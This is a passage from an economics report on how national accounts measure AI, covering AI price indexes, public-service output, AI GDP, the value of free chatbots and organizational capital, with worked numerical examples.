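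A statistician could also object that agencies don't always impute price changes from ordinary surviving products. Sometimes they adjust the replacement's price directly, or impute only from other products that have recently changed. When they do this well, the statistics miss less growth. The estimate ends in 2013, so it can't show whether AI has made the gap larger. AI would widen the gap if AI companies replaced established products faster than earlier entrants did, and if their products were better by a wider margin.

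### Services without a price

Many public services have no price to adjust for quality, and statistical agencies often estimate the services' output from their costs. A productivity gain from AI can then appear as a fall in output. If a tax office whose only cost is wages uses AI to do the same work with 20% fewer staff, its measured output falls by 20% and its measured productivity stays the same.

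Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, argue that an improvement can even make measured TFP fall. They write it as

measured TFP = cost of inputs ÷ f(capital, labour)

where f is the output that the inputs can produce with current technology. One of their examples is a public clinic that starts using a free AI chatbot to screen patients. Suppose it can now handle 25% more cases with the same staff and equipment. Its costs have not changed, but f is 25% higher, so measured TFP drops by 20%.

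A statistician would need to know that f had risen to do that calculation, and would then already have a good measure of the clinic's output. Ordinary growth accounting subtracts input growth from measured output growth, and here both are zero. Erwin Diewert, whose classification of public sector measures Kuosmanen and Zhou build on, therefore expects measured TFP to stay constant when output is measured by input costs.

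Kuosmanen and Zhou show that measured TFP in education, and in health and social work, fell substantially in both the United Kingdom and Finland between 1995 and 2020. They think such figures could be seriously misleading. The decline is hard to reconcile with Diewert's prediction that measured TFP would stay constant, but it doesn't prove that unmeasured improvements are the cause, since a real loss of efficiency could produce the same figures.

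One remedy is to count patients or pupils. Because the services have no prices, agencies combine the counts by weighting each service by its unit cost, and Kuosmanen and Zhou show that this can bring the problem back. Suppose the clinic spends $1 million on 10,000 cases, or $100 each. With the chatbot, it handles 12,500 cases for the same money, or $80 each. Multiplying the new count by the new unit cost gives $1 million again, so the gain disappears. If the agency keeps last year's unit cost of $100, output rises to $1.25 million, which is the correct 25% increase. Their objection therefore applies to an index that updates its unit costs along with its counts, and an agency can avoid it by using the same unit costs for both years.

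Fixed weights don't help when AI replaces an expensive service with a cheap one. Suppose 1,000 patients who used to see a nurse at $100 a visit now use a chatbot at $10 a session and do equally well. If the agency treats these as two different services, measured output falls from $100,000 to $10,000. Measured productivity also falls if the clinic keeps its nurses and uses the time this frees for work that nobody counts, such as longer visits. Kuosmanen and Zhou would value public services by their worth to users, which economists can estimate from surveys or behavior. A nurse visit and a chatbot session that patients value equally would then count as the same amount of care.

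## What AI services cost and where their output is counted

AI services, unlike public services, have prices that can be adjusted for quality, and AI companies post them online. Even so, estimates of how fast those prices are falling range from 7% to 94% a year.

Businesses mostly buy AI by the token, which is a word or part of one. A law firm that wants summaries of contracts connects its software to an AI company's language model and pays a posted price per million tokens. A new model usually costs about as much as the older models it beats. A matched-model index captured the improvement in the new laptop through the discount on the old one, but old AI models seldom get such a discount. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that matched-model indexes fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

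### Pricing a given level of ability

Another approach is to track the price of a level of ability instead of the price of a particular model. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, sort models into tiers by test performance and track the cheapest model in each tier. If a new model matches last year's best at a tenth of the price, the price of that tier falls by 90%, even if last year's model still costs the same. In their data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, the price per token fell by about 97% a year, a factor of 35.

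Newer models also write longer answers, and the length of answers to test questions grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs 1 cent. A year later the price is 29 cents per million, but the answer takes 2,200 tokens and costs 0.063 cents. Although the price per token fell by a factor of 35, the cost per answer fell by a factor of only 16, or about 94%, the rate Korinek and McKelvey use.

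The research group Epoch AI estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of test performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

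Zhu instead built a hedonic index. The first step was to combine 4,605 scores on 64 tests into one capability number for each model, and the second was to fit the regression

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

β is the price premium for a more capable model over a weaker one on sale at about the same time, and the month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability. A model one standard deviation higher on the capability scale typically cost about 1.75 times as much. Over the 18 months, the average model on sale improved by 1.46 standard deviations, which at that premium would normally have more than doubled its price, but the average posted price rose by only 7% a year. In logs, better models lowered the price of a fixed level of capability by 0.58 a year and higher posted prices raised it by 0.07, for a net fall of 0.51, or about 40% a year. The margin of error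 for that fall runs from 10% to 59%.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has an AI price index that covers images and sound as well as text. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the prices for a quality score. According to Zhu, the index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
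|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own price per token | Jan 2025–July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Price per token of all models, adjusted for capability | Jan 2025–July 2026 | 40% |
| OECD | Prices adjusted for a quality score | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | 58% |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a test score | 2023–2026 | 92% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, adjusted for length of answers | 2023–2025 | 94% |

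### Why the estimates disagree

The difference between the cheapest model and the typical one can't fully explain the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. The lowest price fell by 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025 and by 57% a year among those in the top quarter, both far less than 94%.

Timing probably matters more. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Korinek and McKelvey add each new tier to their index the month after it appears, so the index includes these steep early falls. Zhu kept two thresholds fixed at their January 2025 levels. The hedonic index also fell only in 2025, with no decline between January and July 2026. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable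 models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included and how they are weighted. Zhu's hedonic method gives a price decline of 86% a year for 56 models with OpenRouter usage records in 2025, or 95% when models are weighted by usage. The weighted figure is close to the 97% that Korinek and McKelvey found on the same marketplace. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may benefit from new ones sooner than a law firm that has to test each model before using it on contracts. A firm that kept one model for the whole period would have seen something closer to the 7%.

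All these estimates use list prices, so they miss discounts for large customers. Most also measure the price per token or per test question, while customers want finished work. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task, but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. Zhu had only a single measurement, from the summer of 2026, of how many tokens each model uses per task, and had to assume the number had never changed. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they can't confirm or contradict it. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result per task, which Zhu has since withdrawn.

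### Leaked test questions

Every estimate except the matched-model one depends on test scores, which can rise because a test's questions have leaked into models' training data. Ten tests link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu was able to check nine of them and found that six worked differently for models released in different years. This would happen if later models had been trained on the questions, but other differences between the generations could produce the same pattern.

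Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect tests. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the price index changed a good deal. The table shows the index's annual fall under three ways of handling errors in the capability scores.

| Treatment of errors | All ten tests | Without the six suspect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's original plan | 40% | 29% |
| Standard statistical correction | 53% | 30% |
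| No correction | 59% | 32% |

Without the suspect tests, only the estimate in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Under Zhu's original plan, the difference between the two columns could also be due to chance.

Constructing a price index requires knowing how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. When Zhu dropped the suspect tests, the average improvement in standard deviations stayed about the same, but the price premium per standard deviation fell by about half in the second and third rows. Federal Reserve economists used AI test scores to correct software inflation and assumed that the scores measured the size of the gains accurately, so their correction has the same weakness.

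Even an accurate quality score may not rise in proportion to a model's usefulness. The OECD's *AIKoD data* scores transcription models as one minus the share of words they get wrong. A model that cuts its error rate from 10% to 5% therefore raises its score from 0.90 to 0.95, an increase of less than 6%, but it halves the work of a typist who has to correct every error.

### A law firm buys $10 million of AI

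For AI that businesses buy and use up within the year, the choice between 7% and 94% makes no difference to GDP.

Suppose a law firm sells $100 million of legal services to households and buys $10 million of AI services. The AI company has no other customers and buys nothing from other businesses. GDP is $100 million, the sum of the law firm's value added of $90 million and the AI company's $10 million. The next year, the law firm does 5% more legal work at the same prices with the same staff, and again pays $10 million for AI. The table compares two possible price indexes for AI, with everything valued at first-year prices.

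| Change from the first year | AI price index is flat | AI price index falls 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm's real output | +$5.0m | +$5.0m |
| Law firm's real AI input | no change | +$6.7m |
| Law firm's real value added | +$5.0m | −$1.7m |
| AI company's real value added | no change | +$6.7m |
| Real GDP | +$5.0m | +$5.0m |
| Law firm's TFP | +5% | about zero |
| AI company's TFP | no change | +67% |

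If the price index falls by 40%, the same $10 million buys $10m ÷ 0.60 = $16.7 million of AI at the old price. The AI company's real output and the law firm's real input both rise by $6.7 million, so the increases cancel in GDP.

If the price index for AI falls instead of staying flat, measured TFP growth moves from the law firm to the AI company. With a flat index, the law firm appears to do 5% more work with the same inputs. With a falling index, it has used 67% more AI, or 51% in logs. AI makes up a tenth of its costs, so the extra AI accounts for 0.10 × 51% = 5.1 percentage points of output growth, slightly more than the firm achieved. The AI company's measured TFP rises instead, because it has produced 67% more with the same staff and computers. A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI had made law firms more productive, depending on the index used.

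The deflator for legal services is the one that affects GDP here. If the firm had used AI to give better advice instead of more of it, GDP would have grown only if the price index for legal services had been adjusted for the improvement in quality. Even an excellent price index for AI could not make up for a missing adjustment.

If the price index fell as fast as Korinek and McKelvey's, the law firm's AI would be worth $160 million at first-year prices, more than everything the firm sells, and the firm's real value added would be negative. Updating the prices used as weights more often than once a year reduces this problem.

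The AI price index does change GDP when AI services are bought by households, exported or counted as investment. If households spend the $10 million on chatbot subscriptions, a 40% fall in the index raises real consumption by $6.7 million, and no firm's input rises to offset it. A licence for AI software that the law firm will use for several years counts as investment. The software becomes part of the firm's capital, and statisticians subtract its services when they calculate the firm's TFP in later years.

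Countries that buy most of their AI from abroad, however, could record slower growth if they measured its price more accurately. If the law firm were in London and the AI company in San Francisco, British GDP would include only the law firm's value added. A falling price index for AI would turn the firm's gain of $5 million into a loss of $1.7 million, while American GDP would rise by $6.7 million.

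### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey think the cancelling hides too much, because an industry can grow enormously while GDP hardly moves. They propose a separate figure, "AI GDP", which treats all AI computing and research as if it happened on an island. The island imports electricity and human labor, exports AI services, and invests by training new models. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it imports.

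Korinek and McKelvey start with the cost of computing, which they estimate from data centers' electricity use and the rental prices of AI chips. AI companies seldom reveal how they divide their computing, so the two assume that half goes to training and research and half to serving customers. They also assume that AI companies sell services for 1.5 times what the computing costs. For 2025, this gives $109.6 billion of training and $164.4 billion of services. Subtracting $23.2 billion for electricity and labor leaves an AI GDP of $250.7 billion, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

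| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices | 41.9 | 1,132 | 31,213 |

The first two rows grow by about 145% a year. The last grows by about 2,600% a year, mostly because it uses the deflator that falls by 94%. By 2025 it reaches $31 trillion, more than American GDP in 2023, but nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Measuring the same growth at 2025 prices would put AI GDP in 2023 at $0.3 billion, which is also implausible because the industry spent $36.9 billion on computing that year. When prices change this fast, the growth rate can still be informative, but the level at another year's prices means very little.

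The significance of the growth rate depends on how much a better test score is worth. If a 2024 model already summarized contracts well enough for a law firm, a smarter one at the same price adds no value for that job. The firm might also use the most powerful model for simple work, or generate far more text than anyone reads. The deflator would count all of this as more AI, even though the firm's clients gained nothing. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and describe their figures as a measure of potential.

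As an upper bound, they calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed straight into final products. Normal accounting captures much less. In the second case, the law firm's AI input rose by 67% but its output rose by 5%, and only the increase in output counted.

Their argument is about the future, and they don't claim that mismeasured AI is large enough to affect today's headline figures much. Better computer chips mostly helped people do their jobs, so the number of people limited the gains. AI could eventually replace workers. Buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with last year's AI model, and the price might stop falling so quickly. As a result, AI companies' growing capacity would show up in revenue and in ordinary GDP. The argument is reasonable, but it depends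 on how capable AI becomes, which can't be determined from a price index.

### Where the American accounts put AI

AI's contribution to GDP has to be estimated from electricity bills and chip rentals because official statistics have no category only for AI. BEA calculates each industry's output from its supply and use tables, which record who makes and who buys thousands of types of product. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that these tables have three categories for powered woodworking saw blades but none only for AI. Chips are counted under manufacturing, AI programs under software publishing, and other AI work under computer and data services or research and development. All these categories also include much that is unrelated to AI.

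BEA could build a satellite account, a separate set of figures that follows the rules of GDP but combines activity from different industries. It already has one for the digital economy, which made up 10% of GDP in 2022. For AI, BEA would decide which products to include, estimate how much of each category is AI, and add up the output and jobs involved. The estimate is the hardest step, and Highfill and colleagues suggest using chipmakers' financial reports, commercial data and counts of workers in occupations such as data science. In a 2019 government survey, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but later surveys have not consistently included the question.

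Whether the deflator for AI affects GDP depends on how the spending is classified. When an AI company trains a model that it will use for years, the research cost counts as investment, so its deflator affects GDP. When the company sells tokens to a law firm, they count as an intermediate input and cancel out of GDP. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy, and that much AI comes inside products such as Microsoft 365. The 2025 international standard for national accounts classifies AI as a distinct type of software, which will help identify AI as an asset but won't show how much AI the law firm used during the year.

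The American accounts also miss some AI output. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example. Nvidia designs a chip in California and pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make it. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds it into a server, and an American data center buys the server for $50,000. The purchase adds $50,000 to GDP as investment, and the import subtracts the same amount. Nvidia's $30,000 contribution should count as an export, but customs doesn't record it because the chip never crosses the American border on its way to the server maker, so American GDP doesn't rise.

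Epoch AI estimates that this lowered measured American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to mid-2026, using Nvidia's American operating profit as a stand-in for the missing output. BEA confirmed that it lacks the data to record such sales. Taiwan follows the international rules and correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its own GDP, so the value is missing from both countries' GDP. It does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, but that measure has other errors. Official figures also understate productivity, because they include the hours of Nvidia's American engineers but omit most of what they create.

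### Free chatbots

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025 of about 15.5 million paying subscribers for OpenAI and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Household consumption in the national accounts includes the subscriptions but not the free use.

Free use still consumes resources. Suppose an AI company pays a cloud provider $1 billion for the computing that serves its free users. The cloud provider's value added rises by $1 billion, and the AI company's falls by the same amount because it has bought an intermediate input and sold nothing. The free service therefore adds nothing to GDP. If the company covers the loss by charging its subscribers more, GDP counts that money as spending by the subscribers.

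Coyle and Poquiz list three proposals for recording what households receive. Statisticians could count the cost of providing the service as consumption, which would add $1 billion in this example. They could value free use at the price of a similar paid version. With 20 million free users and a $10 monthly subscription, that would add $2.4 billion a year, though many of those users would rather give up the chatbot than pay. Or they could use surveys and experiments to ask people what the service is worth to them.

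The third approach has produced much larger estimates. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), economists asked representative samples of American adults whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month for a given payment. The average payment people required rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the estimated number of adult users grew from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying the number of users by the average monthly value and by 12 gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. In a newer comparison, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual valuations fell between March and July 2026.

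The average depends on a small group. The median payment in March 2026 was $11.40, less than a tenth of the average. In an earlier estimate, which also put the average at $98, about 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1, and 12% would have refused $400, according to remarks by Collis. Joining the published points with straight lines and stopping at $400 gives an average of about $98, half of which comes from the range between $150 and $400. The economists didn't ask about any amount within that range, so the estimate depends heavily on how they filled it in.

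Even a perfect estimate of consumer surplus could not simply be added to GDP, because GDP values things at what buyers pay and consumer surplus is what they gain beyond that. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and would need to be paid $120 a month to give it up adds $20 a month to GDP and gets a surplus of $100. GDP also leaves out the surplus from tap water, which costs far less than people would pay if they had to, so adding only the surplus from AI would make AI look more important than water.

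Surplus can also move in the opposite direction from GDP. If the chatbot became free, the user's surplus would rise to $120 and recorded spending would fall to zero. Some of the surplus probably comes from using free chatbots at work. If the law firm's staff draft more contracts with them, the extra contracts are already counted in GDP, and the accounts credit the whole gain to the law firm because it recorded no AI input.

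## How organizational capital is measured

Firms build their ways of working for themselves and almost never sell them separately, so a way of working usually has no price, unlike a chatbot subscription, which has one even if most users don't pay it. In case D, 20 of the report firm's workers spent a year redesigning the work, and the new way of working should last for years. To value it, economists have to decide what the asset is and who holds it.

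### Routines, matches and key people

Organizational capital is the part of a firm's intangible capital held in its routines, management practices and division of work. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the accumulated result of solving coordination problems. The paper draws on Milgrom and Roberts (1990), who argued that a factory installing flexible new machinery also has to change its job assignments, supplier contracts, information flows and incentives so that they fit together. A firm pays to work this out once and benefits for years, so the spending is an investment. On this view, the asset is mostly in operating procedures, decision rules and the settings of business software, so the firm would keep much of it even if half the staff left.

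Prescott and Visscher's 1980 article *Organization Capital* focuses more on what a firm knows about its people. A firm learns by observation what each employee is good at and assigns tasks accordingly. The report firm may know that one writer is quick with statistics and another is patient with difficult clients. That knowledge raises output, but it is worth little to a rival that employs other people.

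*Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, 2013) treats organizational capital as embodied in a firm's "key talent", the managers and technical staff it can't easily do without. These people can leave and take part of the asset with them, so shareholders have to pay them enough to stay. Suppose the report firm's new way of working is worth $4 million, and the people who designed it could get $3 million from it at a start-up. They can bargain for $3 million, which leaves $1 million for the shareholders. If better AI tools then raise its value at a start-up to $3.8 million, the shareholders are left with $0.2 million, even though the report firm works as well as before.

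To test this, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou read the annual reports of 100 American companies. Among the 50 with the most organizational capital for their size, 48% warned that losing key staff could hurt them, compared with 20% of the 50 with the least. The warnings suggest that companies can lose some organizational capital when key staff leave, but they don't measure how much. Shares in companies with a lot of organizational capital also returned 4.7% a year more than shares in companies with little. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou interpret the difference as compensation to shareholders for the risk that key staff will take more of the profits.

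### A share of managers' pay

The most widely used estimates start from what firms spend. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, in work published in 2005 and 2009, assumed that managers spend a fifth of their time developing the organization. They counted a fifth of managers' pay as investment and added what firms pay management consultants. Investment then builds up into a stock:

K_t = (1 − δ)·K_(t−1) + I_t

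Here K is the stock of organizational capital, I is the year's investment at constant prices, and δ is the share of the stock lost each year as routines go out of date and the people who know them leave.

Suppose each of the 20 workers in case D costs $80,000 a year, including some training. The firm has invested 20 × $80,000 = $1.6 million. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel set the depreciation rate δ at 0.4, so $0.96 million is left a year later. If the firm invests the same amount every year, the stock grows from $1.6 million to $2.56 million, then $3.14 million, and eventually levels off at $1.6m ÷ 0.4 = $4 million, where the yearly loss equals the yearly investment.

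| δ | Stock after five years of investment | Long-run stock | Share of one year's investment left five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $6.6m | $16.0m | 59% |
| 0.15 | $5.9m | $10.7m | 44% |
| 0.20 | $5.4m | $8.0m | 33% |
| 0.40 | $3.7m | $4.0m | 8% |
| 0.60 | $2.6m | $2.7m | 1% |

Nobody can observe the depreciation rate, δ, directly, because there is no second-hand market for routines. Yet it affects the estimate more than almost any other input: lowering it from 0.4 to the 0.15 that Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou use multiplies the long-run stock by 2.7. AI may also change δ, because routines built around one AI tool could lose their value quickly when a better tool comes out.

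Cost is also a poor measure of the asset's value. The redesign cost $1.6 million in pay and training, and the firm gave up reports it could have sold for $2.5 million. If everyone had gone back to their old habits, the formula would still record an investment of $1.6 million.

In practice the method would record less than that, because the 20 workers are writers, not managers. If the firm had paid consultants $1.6 million to do the same job, the whole amount would count. AI could make this undercounting worse, because when a firm uses it to remove a layer of middle managers, the firm is reorganizing itself, but its recorded investment in organizational capital falls along with its total pay to managers.

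Corrado, Hulten and Sichel estimated that official US statistics in 2003 left out about $800 billion a year of business spending on intangibles of all kinds, and more than $3 trillion of intangible capital. Brookings' *Counting AI* still uses these figures, but part of the gap has closed because US GDP has included research and development since 2013.

Luiss, a university in Rome, maintains the EUKLEMS & INTANProd database, which adds the missing assets to the national accounts of many countries. More recent figures come from a related database that Luiss compiles with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026) covers 29 economies, which together invested more than $10 trillion in intangibles in 2025. Organizational capital was the largest category in 2023, at just over 30% of the total, ahead of research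 and development at 21% and software and databases at 18%. In the United States its share was 35%. If that share held in 2025, American organizations invested about $1.7 trillion in organizational capital that year, or 5.5% of GDP.

In Japan the share was only 8.8%. A likely reason is that Japanese firms buy little consulting and leave much of the improvement to people who aren't classed as managers, as in case D. It is less likely that they care little about how to organize work, since Japanese carmakers pioneered lean production.

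WIPO expects AI to affect organizational capital and research more than other intangible investment, as firms rebuild their processes around AI. It reports that most industries outside technology are only beginning to do so. American investment in organizational capital grew by 5.2% a year between 2015 and 2025, but the figures don't separate reorganization for AI from other reorganization, and most of that decade came before ChatGPT's release.

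### Overheads in company accounts

National estimates can't show which firms have more organizational capital. To compare firms, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou used a line in company accounts called selling, general and administrative expenses. It covers costs that accountants can't tie to particular units of output, such as office salaries, training, consulting and information technology. Lev and Radhakrishnan had argued in 2005 that this spending builds organizational capital.

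Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou adjusted it for inflation and put it through the same stock formula, with δ at 0.15. They also needed an opening stock for each company, which they calculated as

opening stock = first year's overheads ÷ (g + δ)

where g is the 10% average yearly growth of overheads. A company with overheads of $1 million therefore starts with $1m ÷ 0.25 = $4 million of organizational capital.

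The figure is too high if some overheads, such as head-office rent, only keep the business running today. Other researchers count only a fixed share of overheads, such as 30%, which would reduce the opening stock to $1.2 million. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou avoid this problem by ranking companies within their own industry. If every company in an industry wastes or uses up the same share of its overheads, the error in the levels doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking is also why their results hold for any δ between 0.1 and 0.5, even though the opening stock falls from $5 million to $1.7 million over that range.

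They checked the ranking against other evidence from 5,917 American companies between 1970 and 2008. Companies near the top spent 2.1% of their assets a year on information technology, compared with 1.2% near the bottom. They also tended to score higher in interviews about management practices, though that link fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance in a sample of 250 companies.

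Top-ranked companies were also more productive, but this supports the measure less than it seems to, because Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou measured productivity by sales. A company that spends heavily on advertising and charges more for the same product would have high overheads and high measured productivity without being any better organized.

### What the stock market pays for

Investors have their own view of what a company's unrecorded assets are worth. Robert Hall and others used it to argue that intangible capital explained much of the rise in American share prices in the 1990s. The simplest version is a subtraction:

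unrecorded assets = market value of shares and debt − replacement cost of recorded assets

If investors value the report firm at $12 million and its offices and computers would cost $5 million to replace, the other $7 million is intangible.

Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang tried in 2002 to find out which intangibles those were. They regressed the market value of large American companies on their recorded assets:

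market value = λ₁ × computers + λ₂ × other physical assets + …

Without unrecorded assets, a dollar of computers should add about a dollar to a company's value. In the regression, it was associated with something like $10. Computers alone can't have been worth ten times their price, because companies would have bought more until the gap closed. The economists proposed that a company with a dollar of computers typically also had several dollars of retraining and redesigned work, and that investors were paying for all of it. However, companies that did well for other reasons may also have bought more computers, and the regression could wrongly attribute some of their higher value to the computers and the changes that came with them.

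Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to how firms work. The S&P 500 index lost about half its value between March 2000 and October 2002. If the report firm's value fell from $12 million to $6 million in a similar crash, its measured unrecorded assets would fall from $7 million to $1 million even if its routines stayed the same. The method would overstate the organizational capital of a firm whose customers can't leave, because investors also pay for market power.

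If Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou are right about key talent, the subtraction misses some organizational capital even when share prices are sensible, because investors pay only for what shareholders will receive. In the earlier example, that was $1 million out of $4 million, and the other $3 million would appear in neither the firm's books nor its share price. In a later paper, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou try to estimate how much capital is missing from both.

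### Waiting for plants to grow

Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) measured organizational capital from the life cycle of factories rather than from data on overheads or share prices. Factories usually open small, grow for many years and eventually close, and Atkeson and Kehoe assumed that they grow because they accumulate know-how. An owner who opens a factory accepts poor returns at first in exchange for good ones later. The later returns have to make up for the early ones with interest, and from that Atkeson and Kehoe could work out how much the know-how earns.

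Suppose a new factory loses $1 million in its first year, breaks even for the next nine, earns one large profit in the eleventh, and then closes. At 6% interest, that profit must be $1m × 1.06¹⁰ = $1.79 million to make the venture worthwhile. If one such factory opens every year, there is always one losing $1 million while another earns $1.79 million. Owners as a group therefore receive $0.79 million a year in income from organizational capital, even though each factory earns only a 6% return on its initial loss.

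Atkeson and Kehoe used a full model and American data on how factories grow to estimate this income at 8% of manufacturing output, according to Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, who warn that such estimates are sensitive to the details of the model. The assumption about why factories grow is also open to question. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that young American plants charged less than established ones, as a business might while it is still winning customers. If plants grow mainly because more people have heard of them, part of the 8% is a return on reputation. Because the method relies on decades of factory histories, it will also be slow to show any effect of AI.

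### What the official accounts count

National accountants use none of these estimates to calculate GDP. They follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts. The United Nations Economic and Social Council adopted a new edition on June 10, 2025 (United Nations, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). The table compares how the two latest editions treat a firm's spending.

| Spending | 2008 standard | 2025 standard |
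|---|---|---|
| Software, including software written in-house | Investment | Investment |
| AI programs the firm owns | Investment, within software | Investment, with a separate line encouraged |
| Research and development | Investment | Investment |
| Data the firm collects and uses for over a year | Running cost | Investment |
| Pay-per-use AI services | Running cost | Running cost |
| Redesigning work | Running cost | Running cost |

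*Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft chapter on digital products for the new edition, treats data as an asset if the firm records and organizes it for use in production, but not if it is merely a by-product of doing business. Some AI programs improve with use. Under the draft's rules, accountants don't record that improvement as new investment, but they may assume that the program will last longer.

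National accounts don't count spending on redesigning work as investment. WIPO estimates that about 62% of intangible investment is missing from official statistics because organizational capital, design, brands and training are excluded. A firm that pays for an AI service to assign tasks and monitor deadlines is arguably renting organizational capital, but the accounts treat the bill as a current expense, like electricity. Bontadini and colleagues would reclassify AI services as investment when a firm uses them to build something durable, such as a model adapted to its own work.

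One argument for leaving organizational capital out is that a firm doesn't fully control it. Black and Lynch made this point in 2005, and it carries more weight if the asset is in people who can resign. It is harder to argue that organizational capital is uniquely difficult to measure, given how statisticians plan to measure data. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, sets out the method that BEA is testing:

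investment in data = scaling factor × sum over occupations of (employees × average wage × share of time spent creating data)

The time shares come mostly from the skills that employers list in job advertisements. They are 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators, 30% for accountants and 10% for software developers. The scaling factor adds the cost of equipment and other inputs. These shares are more detailed than the assumption that managers spend a fifth of their time on the organization, but an advertisement that mentions databases doesn't show how many hours a worker spends on them.

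By this method, American organizations invested $875 billion in their own data in 2024. With BEA's depreciation rate (δ) of one-third, the stock is worth almost $2 trillion. Counting this data as an asset raises measured economic growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024, according to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*. Total factor productivity (TFP) grows slightly more slowly, because the new asset adds more to measured inputs than to measured output. Counting organizational capital could raise or lower TFP, depending on how fast firms are building it.

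The United Nations wants countries to adopt the new standard in 2029 or 2030. A year spent building a client database would then count as investment, as a year spent writing code already does.

### The same program at half the cost

When a firm makes an asset for its own use, there is no sale, so statisticians value the asset at what it cost to make. This method works badly when AI changes that cost.

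Suppose a firm pays 20 programmers $80,000 each to write a program for it every year, and the accounts record $1.6 million of investment. If a free AI tool lets 10 programmers write an equally good program, recorded investment falls to $0.8 million, though the firm gets the same asset.

The fall in dollars may be correct, because if anyone can now write such a program for half as much, it would also sell for half as much. But if the price index used to deflate in-house software follows programmers' wages, and wages haven't changed, real investment wrongly falls by half too. The accounts then show the firm cutting back on software, when it is producing the same software at half the cost. To keep real investment at $1.6 million, the index would have to fall from 100 to 50.

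BEA's experimental index for in-house data tries to allow for this. It tracks the cost of labor and purchased inputs, then subtracts the average TFP growth of two industries, data processing and computer programming, over the past five years. Averaging smooths out erratic figures but delays the correction when productivity jumps. If the 20 workers had been building databases, and AI had doubled productivity in a single year both at their firm and in those two industries while input prices stayed the same, the index would at first have reflected only part of the gain.

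| Year after AI arrives | Price index | Recorded investment | Recorded real investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| 1 | 87 | $0.8m | $0.92m |
| 2 | 76 | $0.8m | $1.06m |
| 3 | 66 | $0.8m | $1.21m |
| 4 | 57 | $0.8m | $1.39m |
| 5 | 50 | $0.8m | $1.60m |

The firm builds an identical database every year. The accounts show investment collapsing by 43% and then booming for four years.

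Even this slow recovery depends on accurate TFP figures for the two industries. TFP in computer programming depends on the industry's price index, and if that index doesn't reflect AI's effect, the correction won't either. BEA's index has risen by 25% since 1997, while storing and processing data became vastly cheaper.

BEA could also err in the other direction, because it uses the same time shares every year. If AI halves the time accountants spend on records and their employer gives them other tasks instead, BEA will still count 30% of their pay as investment in data. Recorded investment falls only if the employer cuts staff.

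The same arithmetic applies to any cost-based estimate of organizational capital. If AI helped 10 workers redesign the report firm as well as 20 used to, recorded investment would fall to $0.8 million a year. The long-run stock would shrink from $4 million to $2 million, even though the firm would be just as well organized.

### Better deflators, token counts and liabilities

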